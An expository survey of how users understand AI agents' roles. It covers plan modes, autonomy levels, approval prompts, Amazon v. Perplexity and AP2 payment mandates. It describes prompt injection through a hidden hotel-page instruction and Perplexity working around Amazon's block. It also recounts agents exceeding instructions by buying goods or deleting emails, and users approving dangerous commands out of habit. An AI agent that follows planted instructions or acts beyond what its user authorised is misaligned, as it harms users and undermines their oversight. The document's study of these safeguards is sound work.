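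The kind of advisor people preferred also changed with the role. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked the advisor that used the participant's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against, which received 40% of the choices. That preference disappeared when they chose advisors for the new tasks. People may like a recommendation that challenges them because they can ignore it, and be less likely to want one from a system that will act on it. But participants could read the advisors' answers only for the dilemmas, so Park and colleagues do not attribute the change to the advisor's role alone.

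The study measures what people want when an advisor's role is clear. It does not measure role misattribution, because participants knew from the questions exactly what each advisor would do. A participant deciding whether an advisor may write and send a reply cannot mistake it for one that only suggests a reply.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, with each person rating nine. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of physical or mental health. In their written answers, many were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. This is close to what the Virginia Tech students wanted, and it explains how someone can welcome help with email but still object to an agent sending it for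 them.

To measure whether users have misjudged an agent's role, researchers would have to pause the agent just before it acts and ask users what they expect it to do next. Fowler would probably have expected a list of prices, while the student who had told OpenClaw to send the email would presumably have expected it to do so. Both might have asked for a confirmation step, but only Fowler would have been wrong about what the agent was about to do.

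## Plan mode and other interfaces that show an AI system's role

Fowler and Yue had to judge from a chat window whether their agents were about to suggest something or do it. *Plan mode* is an interface that separates suggesting from acting. An agent in plan mode can only propose a series of steps until the user tells it to start work. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have had plan modes for some time, and Microsoft has now added one to Excel Copilot, an AI agent that builds and edits spreadsheets.

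### A planning agent and an editing agent in Excel

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft prototype behind the Excel feature. In the paper's example, a user called Khushi turns on plan mode with a button beside the chat box and asks for a household budget. The agent asks what period the budget should cover and what her sources of income are. It then shows a plan in a separate pane, with at most seven steps of one sentence each. Khushi deletes an expense category she doesn't need and asks for a chart. She runs the plan as far as step 4, checks the spreadsheet, and clicks "Execute Plan" to run the rest.

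Two agents do this work. The planning agent can read the workbook but has no tools for editing it. The editing agent carries out the plan and marks each step as pending, in progress or done, but cannot rewrite the plan. Both see the same conversation, and only the user can switch from one to the other. An earlier version used a single agent with instructions for both jobs, which sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning.

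This arrangement would have protected Yue better than her message did, because a planning agent has no delete command to run, even if compaction drops the instruction to wait.

### What 24 people did with the plans

The researchers tested the prototype in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets at least once a week and had some experience with AI tools. Each person did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "Act Mode", where the agent starts editing at once. Some participants built a budget and a schedule, while the others used large datasets to choose a holiday and a film.

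| | Plan mode | Act mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of requirements that came up after the agent had made edits | 14% | 41% |
| People very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 | 23 |
| People who found the outcome unexpected | 5 | 4 |

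With plan mode, much of the discussion took place before the agent changed anything. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, which gave it more information about what they wanted. They also preferred plan mode on most measures of creativity and collaboration, especially when they were building something new. But the finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode, and seeing a plan first did not make the outcome less surprising.

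The study provides no evidence on mode error. Its questionnaire had no question about whether participants knew which mode was on, and they had just seen the controls in a tutorial.

It is also unclear how closely people read the plans. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it in the pane, although 14 liked being able to. Some of the plans were probably fine. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues also suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, as an explanation, and they cite earlier work in which users misjudged plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Users can therefore understand that an agent is only proposing a plan and still miss what is in it.

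Users seem to object to plans more often than to single commands. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

### Forbidding an action and removing the means

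A language model cannot delete a file by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools, such as "read file" or "run command", and the model calls them by name. A designer who wants the model only to plan can write "do not change anything" in its instructions, have the software block forbidden calls, or leave tools that can change things off the list. The first method works only if the model keeps following the instruction.

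*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains why OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, uses the last method. Its main agent hands planning to a second agent, the Planner, whose tools can read and search the code but not alter it. The Planner cannot attempt an edit because the model isn't shown any editing tool. It saves a plan in a scratch folder, the user approves it or asks for changes, and the main agent carries out the approved plan.

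An earlier version of OpenDev switched a single agent in and out of a restricted planning state. Sometimes the agent failed to leave that state, so it could still only read when the user wanted it to do the work, and someone had to release it by hand. Bui reports this from building the software, not from an experiment, so there are no figures for how often it happened or how much safer the new design is.

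The protection also covers only the Planner. OpenDev's main agent keeps all its tools and brings in the Planner only when the user types a planning command or the software detects a request to "plan" or "design" something. If the software failed to recognise "suggest what to delete" as a request for a plan, the user would be talking to an agent that could delete files. Excel's button doesn't depend on this detection, but the user has to remember to press it.

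Some roles are hard to separate by removing tools. Operator used the same browser and the same clicks to search for eggs and to buy them, so OpenAI could not have removed the browser to prevent purchases without also preventing searches. Blocking access to the saved credit card would have been easier. A read-only agent can also do damage, for instance by opening a file of passwords and repeating them in its output.

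### Five levels named after the user's role

Plan mode offers two settings, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

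The paper illustrates the difference by working through one request to the same agent at every level. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. | The user directs everything, and the agent acts only when asked. |
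| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | The user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research and asks the user which topics to explore further. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or the user's agreement to the report's format. | The user can approve or reject, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval. |
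| 5 | Observer | The agent researches, analyses and writes the whole report. | The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off. |

These levels describe how much an agent involves its user, not whether it informs, recommends, acts or decides. An agent at level 5 might only write a report, while one at level 2 might spend money. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2, but that level's label, "collaborator", would not have warned Fowler that Operator might buy the eggs.

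The names may also confuse the people they are meant to help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used the five roles in a draft survey of software developers. Pilot participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot was tiny, but shoppers are unlikely to find the terms easier than software developers did.

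Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A government agency, non-profit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a document with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or setting changed, because either change could affect how the agent behaves.

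In the proposed tests, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a user helps a little more in each round until it does, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because its designers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. Only the first is a design decision, and the certifier would have to study the records of each round to tell which one caused the failure.

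Feng and colleagues propose both the certificates and the tests but have not tried them out. The certificates would mainly be useful to developers and other AI agents, and a traveller could not learn from them whether a booking agent works for the traveller or the airline.

### Approval prompts that people don't read

A common safeguard is to ask the user for approval before each important step, which is what the Virginia Tech students with delegation regret wanted. This works only if users look at what they approve, and Feng and colleagues warn that they may become disengaged and approve without thinking.

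Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that rate is weak evidence alone, but together with the experiment it strongly suggests that many people approve by habit.

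People who check an agent's work carefully do not necessarily check its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who did not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both their awareness of problems and how many requests they approved.

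Developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

Many approval prompts tell users very little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that in 80 of them, actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A preview listing the files that would be lost would be much easier to judge.

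Even a clear preview of one step can leave out information the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, sending a colleague a spreadsheet can look harmless if the preview doesn't show that the agent copied customers' bank details into it three steps earlier.

An agent can also ask for confirmation after it has already made the choice the user cared about. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) complained that Operator asked before it placed an order but had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them. Such an agent has permission to place the order, but it has done more than a shopper wanted if the shopper wanted a list to choose from.

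Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems show whether an action can be undone, and distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Operator could pay with Fowler's saved card, but he had not asked it to buy anything. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. The recommendations draw on what practitioners reported, and the study did not test a prompt built on them.

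### Asking less often

If frequent prompts wear people out, an agent could ask only when something looks risky. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 Americans. Each had an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The agent asked before every message, never asked, or asked only when a second model detected information that might be sensitive.

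People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control than people whose agent asked every time, although they had fewer chances to intervene. They also seemed better at noticing when the agent had revealed something private. Of them, 68% noticed, compared with 62% of those asked every time and 58% of those never asked. The percentages appear to come from 50 people in each group, so the gap between 68% and 62% is only three people and could easily be chance. The finding about perceived control is firmer, but it doesn't show that people knew what the agent would do.

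Anthropic has taken most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Anthropic supports the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the experiment with the testers.

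The change could still mislead people about the agent's role. Someone used to the old default may read a proposed command, expect a prompt, and find that the agent has already run it. Anthropic shows a notice when the default changes, but this won't help people who skim the notice as they skim prompts.

### Permissions by type of action

Users can set rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting", instead of answering prompts one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

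One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The third group was the worst protected, even though its members had set their own limits. Their rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the group did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

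Most participants had avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant a prompt asked them to decide, and they often approved the action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment does not establish why people approved more overreach under their own rules than when they had to judge every action.

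An "ask" rule is still worth something when software enforces it. Yue could not have chosen "never delete", because she wanted the agent to delete emails once she had agreed. An enforced "ask" would have made it stop and wait, which her message in the chat failed to do. Yan's results suggest that the remaining danger would have been Yue herself, approving a long list without reading it. (A signed payment record can prove what someone approved, but it can't make them read it first.)

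### Labels for who is acting

A main AI agent can divide a request among several sub-agents, and the user sees only the result. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose labelling each step with the sub-agent that performed it and the role it played. Their example is an agent that handles publicity for a product launch. It is a "converser" when it asks the manager about dates, a "curator" when it selects press coverage, a "co-author" when it drafts a message for the manager to send, and a "creator" when it publishes a press release itself.

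Fowler and Yue needed to see the change from co-author to creator, because that is when the agent stops preparing something for a person and does it alone. Jang and Sundar want users to see the planned steps before the work begins as well as afterwards. They note that the running log in ChatGPT's agent mode already shows so many steps that few people could review them all.

Labels might also create false confidence. Jang and Sundar warn that users may trust a result more because a "specialist" produced it, or because several sub-agents agreed, even if they all relied on the same faulty source. They proposed the labels in a position paper and have not tested whether the labels help. Users also could not tell from a role label whom an agent serves.

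### What the law requires a system to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires much less than a role label. Its central rule for chatbots is that people must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, although penalties for systems the Act classes as high-risk are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). It places duties on both providers and deployers (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*), and also covers deepfakes and emotion recognition.

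According to *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* (John, 2026), a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines in July to help companies and regulators apply the rules. Friedman (2026) warns interface designers in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that the sparkle icon many products use to mark AI features is not enough.

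Such a notice would have shown Cursor's customers what "Sam" was, but it would not have helped Moffatt, Fowler or Yue, who all knew they were using software. An airline's chat system that opens with "I am an AI assistant" appears to satisfy the rule for chatbots. The traveller still has to work out whether its next message will be a suggestion, a purchase or the airline's final answer on a refund.

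## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the company is acting

Amazon wants AI agents that shop in its store to identify themselves, much as the EU rule requires of chatbots. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for a user without identifying itself as an AI agent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that, under the anti-hacking laws Amazon cited, the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's site.

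### How Comet places an order

Comet runs on the user's own computer and displays web pages like any other browser. It also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a shopper logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to order a phone charger, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to click. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The appeals court adopted this description.

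Amazon receives requests from the shopper's computer and account, so the shopper appears to be acting. But the shopper may have typed only one sentence, while Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate the site.

With an earlier function called "Buy with Pro", Perplexity was plainly the one dealing with Amazon. It placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025). Perplexity agreed to stop in November 2024 after Amazon objected. Comet is more ambiguous because it uses the shopper's own account.

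### Should an agent identify itself?

A browser sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Comet's string named Google Chrome. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked Comet's agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is in a customer's account to watch for security risks. One such risk is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, gives the example of an agent looking for a hotel's cheapest room. The hotel's page could contain a hidden message saying that the user has changed their mind and wants a suite. Amazon also compares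 shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants that choose to take part.

Perplexity replied in a blog post that an assistant must be "indistinguishable from you" (extract reproduced in Sneos, 2025). It argued that the Assistant uses the customer's credentials, permissions and rights, and that companies may not discriminate against people for their choice of AI. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of suppressing a competitor that threatens its advertising and upselling. Amazon does have a commercial interest here, because an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

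Comet's Chrome label is weaker evidence of deception than it seems. Many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers often imitate established ones. Chrome's own user-agent string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. This explains why Comet would present itself as Chrome, but not why it would hide that an agent is doing the clicking. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests under a proposed standard, so agents can identify themselves in other ways.

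A website that recognises Perplexity's agent can block it, so the dispute is mostly about whether a shop may refuse the software its customer has chosen. The dispute also reverses a familiar problem in agency law, where a third party deals with a representative without knowing who the principal is. Amazon knew whose account it was dealing with, but not that an agent was acting for the account holder.

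### Power Ventures and the March injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and under a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026), and she did not consider the user's permission enough.

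The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal. The appeals court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed, so it never took effect.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts on one site and caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court held Power Ventures liable because Facebook had withdrawn its permission, even though users had given theirs.

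Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had received a letter, been blocked and worked around the block. If the *Power Ventures* ruling applied, any website could use an anti-hacking law to stop its customers from using the agent they chose.

Much depended on how the judges pictured the Assistant. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons, Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

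### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

The court first found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as its own means of entry. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that the user enters Amazon's site with the tool's help, and that Perplexity does not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

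This fits the Restatement's view of programs as instruments of the people who use them. But calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it is, because the shopper starts it and sets the goal while Perplexity directs the steps. The court gave great weight to the route the messages took, which also distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the 2016 *Power Ventures* decision focused on permission and largely assumed access.

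An engineer can check the route, but it is a poor measure of control. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre, the shopper could type the same request and receive the same charger, yet Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon. The law firm WSGR advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools use. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman warns of an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

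The court's concern about criminal liability is more persuasive. The CFAA uses the same words for civil claims and crimes, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, shoppers who helped Perplexity enter the site might have committed a crime. The court also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

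### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled only on access under the federal law and its California counterpart, given the evidence at an early stage of the case. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the Assistant does. Cooley notes that an agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with a website could lead to a different result.

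Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers had done. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, it will have disproved the factual claim on which the August ruling most depends.

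Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that Amazon's case against both companies now relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

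### What the ruling means for shoppers

If shoppers are the ones using Amazon's site, they may also be breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the anti-hacking laws or on other grounds.

A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper looks weak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. Shoppers are normally allowed to enter their own accounts. A contract claim is more plausible. According to Kaba's letter, Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, so a customer who shops through Comet may be in breach. Amazon would gain little by suing a customer over a small purchase, but it could try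 to close the account.

Customers' breaches could also matter in a case against Perplexity. WSGR lists tortious interference, which includes inducing someone to break a contract, among the claims the court did not address. To win on that basis, Amazon would probably have to prove that its own customers broke their agreements.

A drawback of making shoppers responsible for identifying the agent is that Perplexity wrote the software and chose how it identifies itself to websites. Shoppers can stop using the Assistant on Amazon, but they probably cannot make it identify itself.

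Perplexity's public statements give users little reason to expect this responsibility. When Amazon sued, Perplexity accused it of not believing in "your right to hire labor", including "an assistant or an employee", Customer Experience Dive reported. In court, Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A user who thinks of the Assistant as an employee may expect loyalty and care from it, but a tool cannot owe those duties.

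Amazon's terms may not correct the mistake. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Someone ordering a charger might not realise that this description could include a browser assistant. The Muse popup is clearer and appears at the relevant moment, but it attributes the violation to the agent. A customer could easily conclude that the problem is between Amazon and Meta, although under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the customer could be the one using the site.

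None of this shows how many users misunderstand their position. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that a class action filed against Perplexity in November 2026 concerns a narrower question, whether a Comet setting that controls access to browsing history works. If it does not, even users who checked their settings could have been wrong about what the software could access. But whether they were right about the setting does not show whether they knew who is responsible for an order.

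Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent departs from its instructions. If Comet had bought Fowler's eggs, the August ruling would suggest that he had accessed the grocery site, since he had sent the agent there, but it would not establish that he had agreed to buy anything. The same is true of a traveller whose agent books a suite because of a hidden message on a hotel's page. In both cases, a court would need evidence of what the person had authorised the agent to buy.

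## Payment records that show what a shopper authorized

Every record of an AI agent's purchase can be accurate and still not show whether the shopper agreed to it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task. The retailer accepted the order because the agent held a valid access token, which the shopper may have approved weeks earlier.

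Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that link with digital signatures. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the shopper is away, and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. A FIDO working group is now developing it alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

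### Who signs what

AP2's central record is the *mandate*, a signed statement of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the shop's payment processor and the "credential provider", such as a digital wallet that holds the shopper's card.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as the items and shops allowed and a maximum amount, while a closed one authorises a particular order. Shoppers who are present see the final order and approve the closed mandates themselves. Shoppers who want the agent to buy later approve open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds a purchase that fits the limits.

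AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker, on the grounds that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. Shoppers therefore give their approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model. Ordinary code must also do all the checking. The table traces a purchase made while the shopper is absent.

| Record, in order | Who signs it | What the signature proves |
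|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout and Payment Mandates | The shopper, or the agent's provider on the shopper's behalf | Someone approved these items, shops and spending limits |
| Checkout | The shop | The shop offered these goods at this price |
| Closed Checkout and Payment Mandates | The agent | This agent chose this order under that approval |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | They accepted or rejected the order and the payment |

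The software links the records by putting a hash of one inside the next. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. A thief therefore can't attach a stolen Payment Mandate to a different order.

### A $199 pair of shoes

The documentation includes sample records for a $199 pair of gold trainers, with a limit of $200. Suppose the shopper had typed "watch these shoes and tell me if they drop below $200", and the agent had misread this request for information as an order to buy.

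The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one pair of shoes from one shop and an open Payment Mandate with a $200 maximum, both valid for an hour. The trusted surface displays the terms. The shopper sees the right shoes and price, assumes she is setting up a price alert, and confirms with her fingerprint.

The price then falls to $199. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that $199 is within the limit and releases a payment token for this order. The shop confirms that the shoes are the ones in the mandate, and its processor takes the payment. The shopper learns of the purchase from a receipt.

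### What the records settle

These records would resolve several common disputes. The shop can prove which shoes it offered and at what price. The shopper's bank can see that the agent stayed within its limit. That limit applies to the whole payment, including any delivery charges, unlike a cap on the fare alone. If the agent had chosen a $240 pair, the credential provider would have had to refuse the payment.

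The protection depends on everyone using the protocol. An agent can pay without a mandate if it shops through an ordinary browser with a saved card, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs.

The records do not establish that the shopper understood what she was approving. Her fingerprint proves that she confirmed a screen, but people often confirm screens without reading them, as Anthropic's experiment with coding agents showed. The agent also wrote the terms on that screen. The mandate has no standard field for her original message, so a person reviewing the dispute would see a clear authorisation to buy and nothing about a price alert. The mandates also would not show whether the shop had paid the agent's provider for the sale.

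The signature may not be the shopper's, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign for her after obtaining her consent, and the sample records carry a provider's key. A record signed this way proves only that the provider vouches for her consent. The provider also supplied the agent that misread her, so it has an interest in the outcome.

An earlier version of AP2 had a field called "Prompt Playback", where the agent stated its understanding of the request in plain language. A sentence such as "I will buy these shoes when the price drops below $200" might have alerted the shopper. The current documentation still requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to purchase. Luitel's proposal is stronger because the provider would keep the original request as well as the structured limits. An investigator could then compare the shopper's "tell me" with the agent's "buy".

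The protocol also doesn't settle who pays. The earlier version listed the evidence for two kinds of "mispick", one where the shopper approves a final basket containing the wrong item and one where the agent violates the signed mandate. The shoe purchase was neither, since the shopper never saw a final basket and the agent did what the mandate allowed. The list was only a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* puts the details of dispute resolution outside its scope.

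### Electronic contracts and the buyer's own agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form contracts, which makes it hard for the shopper to argue that no contract exists. Under the Act, an electronic record is attributed to a person if creating it was that person's act. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that anyone may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. If the shopper confirmed a mandate with her fingerprint, it would be strong evidence against her.

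The Act has two rules on errors. One protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, for example by typing 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website. The buyer can cancel the order if the website gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the buyer promptly reports it, returns the goods and has not benefited from them.

This rule fits the shoe purchase badly because the shopper's own agent misunderstood her, while the shop's system worked correctly. She could argue that the relevant error was her own, because she mistook the approval screen for a price alert. But the screen gave her a chance to catch the mistake, which is what the rule requires.

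The other rule applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure. If only one party follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing the same, the party who complied can avoid the result. Consumer Reports gives the example of an agreed spending limit that a retailer fails to check. AP2 could serve as such a procedure if the shopper and the shop had both agreed to it. A shop that skipped the check and accepted an order for a $240 pair might then have to undo the sale. The rule does not help the shopper with the $199 pair, because everyone followed the procedure and it detected nothing.

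Otherwise, the Act leaves errors to the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer can rarely cancel a contract because of a mistake that the seller neither caused nor had reason to notice, and this shop received a valid order at its listed price. The shopper's best remedy is probably the 30-day return policy in the sample checkout. If her agent had bought concert tickets, she might not have been able to return them.

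### Unauthorized transfers under Regulation E

If the shopper paid by debit card, she might ask her bank for the money back. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a customer's losses from an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

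It is doubtful that the shoe purchase meets any of the three conditions. Software is not a person, so a bank could say that the shopper initiated the payment herself with a tool. She could reply that the agent's provider initiated it, but the signed mandate suggests that she gave the provider authority to do so. She has also received the shoes, although she could argue that goods she never wanted and intends to return are no benefit.

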